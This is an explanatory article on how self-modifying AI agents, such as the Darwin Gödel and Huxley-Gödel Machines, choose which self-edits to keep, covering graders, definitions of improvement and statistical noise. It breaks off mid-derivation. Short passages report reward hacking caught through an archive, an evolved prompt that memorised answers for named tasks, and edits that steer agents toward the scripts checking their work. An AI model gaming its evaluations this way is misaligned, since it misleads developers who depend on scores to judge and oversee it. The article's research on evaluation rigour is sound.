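# Judging whether a self-modified AI model improved: process reward models, regression suites, adversarial tests and human evaluation

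## How a self-modifying system decides which changes to keep

Self-modification is a change that an AI system proposes to its own weights, prompts, tools or surrounding code. Most current examples start from a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to generate text. The weights are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. The model runs inside a *harness*, which consists of the prompts that instruct it, the tools it can call, its memory, and the control code that connects them. The model and harness together form an *agent*, which can work through a task in many steps, running commands and reading the results. In much of the research from 2025 and 2026, the weights stay fixed and the system rewrites only its harness.

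Few proposed changes help, so a self-modifying system needs a test to identify the ones that do. In early 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left a coding agent running for two days to find ways to train a small language model faster. Kahn reported in *The Karpathy Loop* (2026) that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped, or about 3%. This was not strictly self-modification, because the agent edited the training code of a different, much smaller model, but the procedure is the same.

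### The loop

Call the version now in use the *incumbent*. One round then goes like this:

1. The system, or a second model working on its behalf, proposes a change. Applying the change to a copy of the incumbent gives a *candidate*.
2. The candidate attempts a set of tasks.
3. A grader marks the attempts. The resulting score, by which the search decides which candidates to keep, is the *fitness function*.
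4. An *acceptance rule* turns the scores into a decision. If the candidate passes, it becomes the new incumbent and the next round builds on it. If it fails, the incumbent stays.

In *PACE*, the independent researcher ZayxShawn (2026) tested a self-modifying system that must be close to the smallest possible. The agent is a small Qwen2.5 model that answers grade-school math problems. Its weights are frozen, and only its system prompt (the standing instructions it reads before each problem) can change. Each round, a separate language model suggests one edit to that prompt, and the agent tries the edited prompt on a set of 40 problems. The most common acceptance rule, which ZayxShawn calls greedy, keeps an edit if it raises the score at all, even from 25 correct answers to 26.

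*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) formalizes how an agent accepts or rejects modifications. At step k the agent is a pair Aₖ = (M, Cₖ), where M is the fixed model and Cₖ is the current harness. A modification c produces the candidate Aₖ ⊕ c. If the candidate passes validation, Aₖ₊₁ = Aₖ ⊕ c; otherwise Aₖ₊₁ = Aₖ. An adopted modification is a real improvement if J(Aₖ ⊕ c) > J(Aₖ), where J is the agent's expected reward, averaged over all the tasks users might give it and over the random variation in its outputs. Nobody can observe J directly, so the acceptance rule uses an estimate based on as many tasks as the developers can run.

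A self-modifying system uses its scores on a *selection set* of tasks to decide which changes to keep. A *held-out set* is a set of tasks used to measure the result and never to choose a candidate. In ZayxShawn's experiment, the 40 problems are the selection set, and a separate pool of 120, which the acceptance rule never uses, is the held-out set. Many published papers, however, call a set "held-out" merely because the model wasn't trained on it, even when the loop uses it every round, and ZayxShawn does the same. Karpathy's experiment had a check closer to the strict sense. Applying the 20 chosen changes to a larger model also cut its training time, with a speed-up of 11%.

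Graders also differ in what they score. An *outcome reward* scores only the final result, such as whether a math answer matches the reference or a bug fix passes the project's tests. Process scoring grades the intermediate steps, such as each line of a derivation or each command an agent issues. Outcome rewards usually require fewer resources and leave less to dispute, but they give full marks to a right answer that came from wrong reasoning, and they don't show where a failed attempt went wrong.

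Some systems divide the fourth step in two. In *AgentEvolver* (2026), an isolated interpreter first checks that a new component loads and has the required structure, and the framework archives it under a version number. The decision to keep the component comes later and depends on evidence from test cases.

### Weights, prompts and code

A prompt change is an edit to text. ZayxShawn's proposer can add, rewrite, delete or merge instructions, so a typical candidate might differ from the current prompt by a one-sentence instruction to work step by step. The system undoes a change by restoring the old text.

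Changes to harness code go further. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites itself. One of its edits added a function that inspects the agent's proposed fix for a software bug. If the fix is empty or alters only test files, the harness resets the project to its starting state and has the model try again with a note explaining why earlier attempts failed, for up to three attempts in total. The underlying model is as capable as before, but it wastes fewer attempts. Code changes are also easy to undo, provided someone stored the previous version and noticed the fault. Cai and colleagues describe a production system called MOSS that asks for the user's approval before it deploys a change to its own source code and can roll the change back if the updated system fails its health checks.

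Changing a model's weights requires training. For instance, a model might write its own practice problems and solutions, and a training run would then adjust its weights to make the successful solutions more likely. Restoring a saved copy of the old weights is easy, but it undoes everything the model has learned since that copy was made. An engineer can delete one bad sentence from a prompt and leave the rest alone, but has no comparable way to remove one bad lesson from a network after further training. Each candidate change also needs a training run before anyone can test it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues envisaged agents that rewrite their own training scripts, but left this for future work because of the compute required. The compute needed for training also helps explain why so much of the evidence about acceptance rules comes from changes to prompts and code, and why that evidence can be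 applied to weights only with some caution.

### The Gödel machine: no change without a proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the strictest acceptance rule in the literature, under which a theoretical machine rewrites its own software only after proving that the rewrite is worth making.

The machine starts with two programs. One deals with the outside world and collects reward. The other searches for proofs, and it reasons from a set of axioms that describe:

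- how each instruction changes the state of the hardware
- what computation costs, and which inputs count as reward
- how the environment may respond, which can be as weak as a set of possible probability distributions
- the machine's own initial software
- the utility function u, typically the total reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life

The searcher produces pairs, each consisting of a candidate rewrite and a proof about it. It looks for one particular kind of conclusion, which Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

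u(switch to the rewrite now) > u(carry on with the present software)

When the machine finds a proof that a rewrite would be an improvement, it runs the rewrite. It can rewrite any part of its software, including the proof searcher. It can even change its utility function, if the new one is provably better by the standard of the old one.

The value of continuing with the present software includes the value of continuing the search, and so accounts for any better rewrite the search might later find. A proof that switching now is worth more therefore shows that this rewrite beats waiting for another. Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem states formally that, given the utility function and assuming the axioms are consistent, the machine does not get stuck on a change that looks good locally but blocks something better. A lucky run on a small set of tasks also cannot lead the machine to accept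 a bad change, because its acceptance rule does not rely on a sample.

The drawback is that the machine must reject any change it cannot prove is an improvement. Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a machine with limited time and memory will also miss many provable ones. Schmidhuber thought many useful improvements would still be provable. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of one of the searcher's own subroutines saves more time than it takes to install the faster version.

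For an agent built on a language model, even writing the axioms is a problem. Zhang, Hu and colleagues say that proving a change beneficial is impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions. They give the example of adding a tool that runs tests, which seems useful for a coding agent but may help one and confuse another, depending on how the model was trained and what it is working on. A proof would need axioms that describe which tasks will arrive and how a network with billions of weights will respond to the tool on those unseen tasks. Schmidhuber's axioms can include probabilities, but someone has to supply accurate ones for the model and its users. No one knows how to do that, and a much stronger theorem prover would not solve this problem.

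In earlier practical work, Schmidhuber used the *success-story algorithm*, which looks back from time to time at the changes a learner has made to itself and undoes those that were not followed by a measured acceleration in reward. He considered it theoretically much less powerful than the Gödel machine, but it is the closer ancestor of what people build now.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine: measurement in place of proof

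The Darwin Gödel Machine also rewrites itself, but Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced the required proof that a change helps with scores on two coding benchmarks. SWE-bench contains real issues from open-source Python projects, and they used the subset that humans had checked for solvability. Polyglot contains programming exercises in several languages. The first agent was deliberately simple, with a frozen model, a tool for running shell commands and a tool for editing files. Only the agent's code, including its prompts and workflow, could change.

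In each iteration, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the chosen agent failed and drafts one general improvement, worded like a feature request to a software team. The agent then implements the request in its own code. For SWE-bench, o1 also sees the benchmark's private tests for the failed task, which the agent never sees while solving it. Although o1 is prompted to avoid fixes specific to one issue, its proposals still use information from the selection set.

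The loop described earlier has a single incumbent. The Darwin Gödel Machine has an *archive* instead. Every new agent enters it as long as its code runs and it can still edit a codebase, even if it scores worse than its parent. Scores matter at the next stage, when the system draws parents for new agents at random with unequal odds. An agent with benchmark score α (as a fraction) and n working children gets the weight

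w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

and its chance of selection is its share of the total weight. So an agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5, while a childless agent at 20% gets about 0.05. After four working children the stronger agent is down to 0.1. Good agents get most of the attention, neglected ones catch up, and any agent short of a perfect score can still be drawn. This leaves a route out of dead ends. In the SWE-bench run, the line leading to the best agent twice dipped below the score of a parent, at iterations 4 and 56, before it produced something better than all its predecessors. A greedy rule would have thrown both of those agents away.

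Testing is the expensive part. Running 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, and a full run of 80 iterations took about two weeks and $22,000. Zhang, Hu and colleagues therefore tested in stages:

- All new agents attempt 10 tasks, mainly to show that they can still edit code.
- Those that can do so attempt 50 more.
- On SWE-bench, an agent that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive attempts another 140, for a total of 200.

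Polyglot runs stopped at the second stage, and an agent had to score above 40% on the first 10 tasks to reach it. The system therefore measures the top-scoring agents more precisely and evaluates most agents on only a few dozen tasks.

Over the 80 iterations, the score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. At the time, the best human-designed open-source agent that the benchmark's maintainers had verified scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. This is a fairer measure than the larger gain, from 14.0% to 38.0%, on the 50 Polyglot tasks used to guide the search. These results date from the era of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini and are now of historical interest.

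Better evidence comes from tasks that played no part in selection. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's 14.2%. The agent evolved on Polyglot improved less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% against the starting agent's 20.0%. The SWE-bench agent's code also worked with a model it had not evolved with. Using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the tasks, while the original code solved 19.0%. Some of the changes were evidently useful in general. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran two control experiments to find out where the gains came from. When the original agent made all the modifications, progress tapered off early. When the system kept only its latest version, one bad change made later improvement harder.

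The design assumes that a system that scores better at coding is also better at modifying itself. The archive also serves as an audit trail. Sakana AI reported in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the developers used it to catch instances of *reward hacking*, in which the system raised its score without achieving what the score was meant to measure.

### Hyperagents: an editable improver, a fixed test

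Several groups have built on this design. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by a measure computed over an agent's whole line of descendants, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets the system edit a part that the original agents could not, the hand-written procedure that turns failures into improvement requests. It combines the agent that does the tasks and the agent that proposes modifications into one fully editable program. The model's weights again stay frozen.

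They also separated their tasks more carefully. In two of the four domains, the grader compares the agent's verdicts with those of humans, which makes overfitting to the training tasks a greater risk. Selection in these domains therefore uses scores from a validation set, and every domain has test tasks used only for the final measurement. In one domain, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a given AI paper. The median test score over five runs rose from 0.0 to 0.710, compared with 0.630 for an existing hand-built reviewer. The first agent scored zero only because it did not put its answers in the required format. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that humans had adapted to the task scored 0.590, but the difference between it and the system that scored 0.710 was not statistically significant.

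In one experiment, what a system had learned about making improvements carried over to a new subject. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and a robotics task, and gave them 50 iterations to produce a grader for Olympiad-level math. With the modifying part held fixed, they reached a median test score of 0.630, while the initial hyperagent remained at 0.0 under the same conditions. Transferring the modifying part alone gave 0.620. The benefit over a longer run is less clear. With 200 iterations and self-modification switched back on, starting from scratch reached 0.610 and starting from the transferred hyperagents reached 0.640, again not a significant difference. Wen and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about the whole field in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, finding that systems can keep useful changes and sometimes get better at producing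 them, but that nobody has yet shown reliably accelerating self-improvement.

In the main experiments, the hyperagents could not edit the evaluation or the rule for choosing parents. In this respect they had less freedom than a Gödel machine, which may rewrite its own acceptance rule because it must first prove that the rewrite is useful. A system that relies on measurement has no such guarantee, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues cite safety and experimental stability among their reasons for keeping these parts fixed.

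### Four kinds of grader

The Darwin Gödel Machine used a benchmark score, which is an outcome reward. Developers supplement or replace such scores with four other kinds of evidence.

- A *process reward model* (PRM) is a trained model that scores each step of a piece of reasoning or of an agent's work.
- A *regression suite* is a fixed collection of tests, rerun after every change, that checks for *regressions*, the loss of something the incumbent could do; *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) applies a related check, in which the agent writes new rules for its own behavior and the runtime retains only those that pass an evidence test on replayed cases.
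- *Self-generated adversarial evaluation* uses tests or judges that the improving system itself produces to expose its own faults, as in *Verify by Doing* (2026), where the evaluators whose findings govern which changes the system adopts are themselves open to revision.
- Human evaluation outside the loop asks people to judge the finished system, and keeps their verdicts away from the search so that it cannot adapt to them.

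## What counts as an improvement

By the time a self-modifying system keeps a candidate, its designers have already decided what "better" means. People use the word in at least four senses, and a change can be better in one and worse in another.

Write A for the incumbent, A′ for the candidate, and J_D(A) for A's expected reward on tasks drawn from a distribution D.

- *Expected reward* improves if J_D(A′) > J_D(A), where D is the mix of tasks that users bring.
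- *Equal-compute performance* improves if A′ still beats A when both may spend the same amount on each task, in tokens, money or time. The incumbent may spend its share in any simple way, including trying again.
- *Transfer* improves if J_V(A′) > J_V(A), where V is a named collection of tasks unlike those in the selection set.
- *Capacity for further improvement* rises if k more rounds of modification starting from A′ would end, on average, with a better agent than k rounds starting from A.

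### One change, four verdicts

Suppose 90% of the tasks a company's staff give a coding agent are Python bugs and 10% are server configuration jobs, but the selection set contains only Python bugs. The incumbent attempts each task once and succeeds half the time on both kinds. The candidate adds a rule that, unless the tests pass, it must write a note on what went wrong and try again, up to three attempts in total. It must also save a log of every attempt.

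On Python bugs, success rises to 60%. On server jobs it falls to 30%, because they come without tests and the agent treats correct work as failed and redoes it. Overall success is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 30% = 57%.

The old agent would have done better than the new one with the same money. It solves 65% of the Python bugs when it makes three fresh attempts at each and keeps any that passes the tests. The new agent does worse because the notes tend to send it back to its first idea. But the logs help whoever proposes the next change, so later rounds make more progress when they start from the new agent than from the old one.

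| Measure | Incumbent | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward on the users' mix | 50% | 57% |
| The same mix, with compute for three attempts | 63.5% | 57% |
| Transfer to server configuration | 50% | 30% |
| Best agent after ten more rounds, on the users' mix | 60% | 66% |

On the selection set the score goes from 50% to 60%, so a greedy rule would keep the change.

### The same split in real agents

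*Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four methods for evolving a harness. Each method was run from two starting harnesses on two benchmarks, producing 16 final agents. The underlying model, GPT-5.4, stayed fixed while prompts, skills or code changed. Each starting agent and each final agent then attempted every task eight times.

One of the evolved agents improved its average success rate from 65.9% to 70.2% on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line jobs, and each attempt cost 17% less. But its average success rate fell from 23.5% to 21.1% on DeepSWE, a set of longer programming projects that played no part in its evolution.

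Even expected reward involves a choice about what to reward. Wang, Wang and colleagues report both *reliability*, the average success rate, and *coverage*, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in eight attempts. For four of the 16 agents, one measure rose while the other fell. A programmer who can check an answer and ask again may care mostly about coverage, while a bank customer who gets one conversation with an automated agent needs reliability.

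Compute is ambiguous in a similar way, because an agent that costs more per attempt can cost less to solve the same share of tasks. Eight of the 11 agents with improved reliability cost more per attempt than the agents they started from. One of these eight, tested on simulated customer service for a bank, solved 56.7% of the tasks at least once within four attempts, at about $3.56 per task. Its ancestor took eight attempts and $6.23 per task to reach 54.6%.

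*AI4AI-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can design better training algorithms, applies the equal-compute standard to training. It runs the project's original code and the agent's version with the same hardware, the same twelve hours and the same evaluator, so only the code differs.

*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether gains transfer to changed conditions, using simulated financial trading. The agents could change only their stored memories and skills (written instructions they consult later). After five learning episodes, the researchers tested them on new episodes of the same kind and on episodes with different opponents or a different presentation of the market. In the benchmark's own units, a method called SkillOpt beat a non-learning baseline by 0.763 on the similar episodes but fell 0.273 short of it on the altered ones. SkillBoost, which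 the researchers developed themselves, did best, but it kept only about a third of its gain over the baseline, which dropped from 1.597 on the similar episodes to 0.537 on the altered ones.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine's argument

Capacity for further improvement is the hardest of the four to measure, since the evidence lies in the future. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a coding score as a stand-in. The argument for doing so has two premises and a conclusion:

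1. Modifying oneself is a coding task, because an agent's design is a code repository.
2. The benchmark measures coding ability.
3. So an agent with a higher benchmark score is a better self-improver.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues call this link a key assumption of their work.

The agent's part in self-modification is a coding task. It receives a feature request and edits its own repository, much as it would edit any other. But a separate model decides what to request, using a fixed procedure, so the requests don't get better just because the agent becomes a better programmer.

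Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, two of whom worked on the original system, later described the assumption as limiting. They point out that an agent that gets better at writing poetry does not necessarily get better at editing its own code. They also devised a way to measure the two skills separately, called *improvement@k*. They hold a modifying agent fixed, let it produce k new versions of a task-solving agent, and select the version with the best validation score. They then measure how much better that version does on test tasks than the starting version.

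The math-grading transfer described earlier used this measure with k = 50. Transferring only the modifying agent scored 0.620, while transferring only the task-solver that had evolved on other subjects scored 0.100, with a wide confidence interval from 0 to 0.560. Agents from a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that humans had adapted to those other subjects scored 0.0. So, at least outside coding, an agent can be good at a task without being good at making improvements.

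*Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) lists the usual reasons to doubt that benchmarks measure coding ability. Tasks may have leaked into training data, their descriptions differ from what developers ask for, weak tests accept wrong fixes, and results vary from run to run. The paper also cites Shibaev and colleagues, who found that optimizing an agent for one coding benchmark brought only limited gains on others.

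The Darwin Gödel Machine's results are mixed evidence of a general improvement in coding. An agent that evolved only on Polyglot's Python tasks also did much better than the starting agent in other programming languages, which suggests a real gain. But the agent from the main Polyglot run, which evolved with o3-mini as its model, scored barely higher than the starting agent when Zhang, Hu and colleagues swapped in other models. It solved 33.3% of the full benchmark with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against 32.0% for the starting agent, and 36.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, against 35.6%. Many of the changes that evolved in that run probably compensated for weaknesses particular to o3-mini.

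The conclusion follows only with the further premise that differences in coding ability between these agents are large enough, and of the right kind, to affect the quality of their self-modifications. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a benchmark score shows whether the current agent solves the sampled issues, but not whether an update based on one issue helps with a later one. In the control experiment, the original agent made every modification and progress tapered off early, which is some evidence for the premise.

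Wang, Wang and colleagues studied a related question, whether a high-scoring agent is a good one to build on. They formed four pools of four evolved agents and used the same external procedure to make three modified versions of each agent. The highest-scoring agent did not give the largest average gain in any of the pools. This is partly because they measured gains from the original agent's score, so if that agent scored high by luck, or close to the ceiling, its modified versions will seem disappointing.

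They also tried three existing selection rules based on training or validation scores. On average, these rules picked the best parent 59.5% and 55.7% of the time in the two coding pools, where chance would give 25%, but only 17.5% and 8.8% of the time in the two banking pools. The experiment covered only four pools, and the parents did not modify themselves, so it provides little evidence on whether good coders make good self-modifiers. It does suggest that how useful a score is for choosing a parent depends on the domain.

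### Clade-metaproductivity

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, values an agent by how well its descendants do. In biology a clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants, a notion associated with Julian Huxley, which explains the name. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, treat the archive of agents as a family tree and define the *clade-metaproductivity* (CMP) of an agent a in the current tree T as

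CMP(T, a) = E[ max J(a′) ], with the maximum over all a′ in the clade of a in the final tree.

J(a′) is the share of tasks that agent a′ solves on average. The expectation E averages over the ways the search might unfold if it modifies agent a now and continues until the budget runs out. In practice, the search cannot observe J and must return the agent it scores highest, so the general definition replaces the maximum with that agent's J.

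CMP depends on the search procedure and the remaining budget as well as on the agent. A strong agent with no prospect of improving is worth more than a weak one with a promising design if only one round is left, but the order may reverse if there are a hundred.

#### What Theorem 1 shows

Theorem 1 states that access to the true CMP is enough to implement a Gödel machine, under a set of conditions that Wang, Piękos and colleagues call Assumption 1:

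- Only the quality of the final agent counts, with no reward along the way.
- Trials are repeatable, so an agent's expected result on a task does not depend on when it tries or on what happened before.
- Searching for proofs uses none of the budget.
- Each self-modification uses exactly one unit of the budget.

The proof also assumes that the budget is finite and known, and that the utility function is fully known to the machine. At each step, the machine keeps either a parent or its child. The agent it keeps produces the next child, and the machine can never return to an agent it has dropped, so the final agent must come from the clade of the one it keeps now. The expected final result of keeping an agent therefore equals that agent's CMP, and the machine acts optimally if it always keeps the agent with the higher CMP, or the parent if they tie.

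The theorem assumes a perfect oracle for CMP. Knowing the true CMP means knowing how the rest of the search will turn out on average, which is about as hard as what Schmidhuber's proof searcher had to establish. The theorem's conditions also remove two difficulties that his original machine faced: proofs take time, and the machine has only one lifetime in which to collect reward. The theorem gives a reason to aim at CMP, but it doesn't guarantee the result for a search that uses an estimate of CMP.

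#### The estimate

The Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates an agent's CMP by pooling the test results of its whole clade:

estimated CMP(a) = tasks passed in the clade / tasks attempted in the clade

Suppose an agent has passed 8 of 20 tasks, and its two descendants have passed 15 of 25 and 33 of 55. Its own score is 40%, but its estimated CMP is 56/100, or 56%. CMP is defined using a maximum, but the estimate uses an average. To narrow the gap, the system gives more tests to agents that are doing well, so they count for more in the average.

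At each step, the search either makes a new agent or tests an existing one. It makes a new agent whenever the number of agents is no more than N^0.6, where N is the number of tests so far, which allows about 55 agents after 800 tests. It picks the parent by *Thompson sampling*. For each agent, it draws a random value from the range that its clade's record makes plausible, and the agent with the highest value becomes the parent. An agent with a short record has a wide range, so it is sometimes picked. The search uses the same method to choose which agent to test on each task, but with the agent's own record instead of its clade's.

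A new agent has no descendants, so its estimated CMP is its own score. The estimate helps when choosing between established lineages, but adds nothing to that score when deciding whether to accept a new agent.

#### How well it predicts

To check the estimate, Wang, Piękos and colleagues used finished search trees to find the best average score among each agent's descendants. They correlated this score with the measure each method uses to choose parents. The Darwin Gödel Machine and an earlier system called SICA (Self-Improving Coding Agent) use the agent's own score. For the clade estimate, the researchers left out the agent's own tests and the entire branch containing its best descendant, because including them would have made the comparison circular. The weighted correlations give more weight to predictions based on more tests.

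| Predictor | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score (SICA) | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Own score (Darwin Gödel Machine) | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Clade estimate (Huxley-Gödel Machine) | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

The Darwin Gödel Machine's conclusion holds only weakly. Higher-scoring agents tend to have better descendants, but a correlation between 0.285 and 0.406 accounts for only 8% to 16% of the variation. The clade estimate correlates more strongly in every column, though without the weighting its lead over SICA on SWE-bench shrinks to 0.512 against 0.444. The target is also imperfect, because an agent with many descendants has more chances at a high maximum score, and each method gives more descendants to the agents it favors.

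#### Results against the Darwin Gödel Machine

In the direct comparison, every method started from the same agent and could use up to 800 task evaluations. The methods changed only the agents' code, including their prompts. The starting agent solved 40% of 60 SWE-bench tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's final agent solved 56.7%, the Darwin Gödel Machine's 53.3% and SICA's 50.0%, though SICA broke down after 360 evaluations. On Polyglot, the starting agent solved 20.3%, and the three final agents solved 30.5%, 27.1% and 25.4%, in the same order.

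The difference between 56.7% and 53.3% is two tasks out of 60. The reduction in processor time is clearer, at 517 hours against the Darwin Gödel Machine's 1,231 on SWE-bench and 347 against 2,385 on Polyglot. But much of that reduction comes from running modifications and tests in parallel, which is separate from the idea of judging agents by their clades.

A larger run used all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 8,000 evaluations, and raised a stronger starting agent's score from 53.2% to 61.4%. The final agent solved 40.1% of the SWE-bench Lite tasks that do not overlap with that set, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent and 39.6% for SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent running the same model. This is good evidence that the improvement transfers to unseen tasks of the same general kind. None of these results measures whether the final agent is better at producing improvements,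 but under Assumption 1 that would not matter, because the search is over.

Later systems keep the family tree but change what guides the search. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) uses a judge to compare agents before their test runs finish. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) also crosses agents from separate lines. In one of its Polyglot comparisons, its chosen agent had solved 91% of 35 tasks, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine's chosen agent had solved 71% of 14. There were too few tasks to rank the two methods with much confidence.

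### Do gains carry over when new tasks arrive?

Most studies optimize an agent once, on tasks that never change. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, instead added new tasks halfway through. They took 22 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, using the 12 with a 15-minute limit for the first phase and adding the 10 with a 30-minute limit for the second. Three optimizers started from the same agent, which ran GPT-5.5 with fixed weights:

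- GEPA rewrote the system prompt.
- Meta Harness edited the harness code.
- RELAI-VCL could edit prompts, tools and code, and rejected any candidate that broke something the agent could already do.

Each optimizer had 200 trial runs to improve the agent on the first 12 tasks. The researchers tested the resulting agent on those 12 and then, with no further changes, on all 22. Each optimizer then had another 200 runs on all 22 tasks before a final test. In every test the agent tried each task twice.

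| Agent | First 12 tasks | All 22, before second phase | All 22, after second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 62.5% | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| GEPA | 70.8% | 54.5% | 72.7% |
| Meta Harness | 66.6% | 68.2% | 59.1% |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% | 72.7% | 77.3% |

A conventional study would stop at the first column, where all three optimizers look successful. On new tasks, GEPA's advantage disappeared. Its prompt had grown from 5 lines to 103 and included lessons for three named tasks, one of which gave the required file path for a web page. Meta Harness had made more ordinary repairs, such as detecting more reliably when a command has finished, and these also helped on the new tasks.

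The middle column understates the contrast because it mixes old and new tasks. With the first-phase results subtracted, the success rates on the ten new tasks are 50% for the starting agent, 35% for GEPA, 70% for Meta Harness and 65% for RELAI-VCL. By this measure, Meta Harness transferred slightly better than RELAI-VCL, although the difference is one attempt out of 20.

In the second phase, every candidate that Meta Harness produced did worse than the incumbent, but the study reports one of them as its final agent. With an acceptance rule that kept the incumbent unless a candidate beat it, the score would have stayed at 68.2%.

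Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi conclude that gains compounded only when the search itself guarded against lost abilities. That may be right, but they work for the company that makes their method, RELAI-VCL, which could also edit more parts of the agent than rival methods could. Some of its edits add instructions to look for the scripts that will check the agent's work. Those instructions could improve results across a whole benchmark without helping a user whose task has no such scripts.

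The study also measures one aspect of the agent's capacity for further improvement, namely whether the first round left a good starting point for the second. It does not measure whether the agent became better at modifying itself, because separate models proposed all the changes.

### What a grader has to state

Optimizing for one kind of improvement can damage another. Lin and colleagues let an updater propose four candidates at each step instead of one, and choose among them using validation runs. The best available candidate improved, and performance on similar new episodes rose by 0.186, but performance on the altered episodes fell by 1.463.

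A grader's verdict therefore needs a statement of which improvement it measures, and each kind calls for different details:

- For expected reward, whose tasks the score represents, and whether the agent gets one attempt or several.
- For equal-compute performance, the incumbent's score when it has the candidate's budget.
- For transfer, which other tasks the grader used, and how they differ from the selection set.
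- For capacity for further improvement, how many further rounds the grader ran from each version, and whether the agent or a separate model made the modifications.

What counts as an improvement depends on the decision being made. A developer deciding whether to release an agent needs to know its expected reward and cost, while choosing the next parent in a search requires an estimate of how well that parent's descendants will perform. By itself, a score on the selection set estimates expected reward on similar tasks.

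## Why a higher score may be noise

A score on the selection set comes from a limited number of tasks, so it can be too high or too low by chance. A greedy rule keeps whichever candidate scores higher, so it tends to pick candidates whose scores are too high. This happens even when the tests are sound and the system hasn't found a way to exploit them.

### Comparing two versions on the same tasks

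The simplest way to reduce the noise is to give the incumbent and the candidate the same tasks, so that neither does better by drawing easier ones. On each task, both versions succeed, both fail, only the candidate succeeds (a win), or only the incumbent does (a loss). With W wins and L losses among n tasks, the measured gain is

Δ̂ = (W − L) / n

Tasks on which both versions succeed or both fail cancel out when the scores are compared, so only the *discordant* tasks, where one version succeeds and the other fails, give evidence about which is better.

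When two versions of a model are tested on the same n tasks, the variance of the measured gain is (q − Δ²)/n, where q is the share of all tasks that only one version solves and Δ is the true gain. Suppose two equally good versions each solve 60% of tasks, and only one of them solves the task in 10% of cases. If each were tested on a separate set of 40 tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 11 points. Testing both on the same 40 tasks reduces it to 5 points, which is still twice the gain from one extra correct answer.

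In ZayxShawn's experiment, a rise from 25 correct answers to 26 would satisfy the greedy rule. The new prompt could have gained one correct answer and lost none, or gained five and lost four. If neither prompt is better, each task whose result changes is equally likely to be a gain or a loss. A worthless edit that changes the result on nine tasks therefore has an even chance of acceptance, however many other tasks there are.

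A model can appear to improve when it hasn't changed. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran an untrained Qwen3-8B model twice on the same 200 math problems, with random word sampling turned off. On the second run, the model appeared to have learned 6 problems and lost 9. Most of these differences arose because servers process requests in batches, which can slightly alter the computation. When they sent requests one at a time instead of 64 at once, the number of changed results fell from 16 to 4. Results were more reliable when they sampled 128 answers per problem and counted a problem as changed only if its success rate moved clearly past one half. By that measure, only one problem changed between the two runs of the untrained model.

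Xu and colleagues, who studied changes to weights, recommend running every evaluation on an untrained copy of the model to see how much it appears to change. A common measure of new ability counts problems that the original model never solved in 128 attempts and the trained model solved at least once. In one comparison, an untrained copy solved 7 of the 25 problems that the original never solved. Requiring two successes instead of one reduced this to zero, but the false-positive rate across 110 comparisons was 5.8%, so a single comparison isn't enough.

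### The winner's curse

Many systems test several candidates in a round and keep the one that scores highest. The highest of several noisy scores is probably high partly by luck, so on average it overstates how good the winner is. Statisticians call this bias the *winner's curse*.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive its size. Suppose a round has K candidates, and write the measured gain of candidate k as

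Δ̂ₖ = Δₖ + c + ηₖ

- Δₖ is the candidate's true gain over the incumbent. True gains vary between candidates with standard deviation s.
- c is an error that all the candidates share, because they face the same incumbent on the same tasks. If the incumbent had bad luck on this set, every candidate looks good.
- ηₖ is the candidate's own error. Its variance is v/n, where v is the variance per task between candidates and n is the number of tasks.

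The model treats all three as independent and normally distributed. The derivation then has three steps:

1. The shared error c moves every score equally, so it has no effect on which candidate wins. The measured gains spread around the round's average with standard deviation σ = √(s² + v/n), which combines real differences with luck.
2. The highest of K draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, κ standard deviations above the mean. For four draws κ is about 1.03, and for sixteen it is about 1.77. The winner's measured lead over the average candidate is therefore σκ.
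3. Real differences account for a fraction h² = s²/σ² of the variance, so on average only that fraction of the lead is real.

The winner's measured gain exceeds its true gain, on average, by

(1 − h²) σκ

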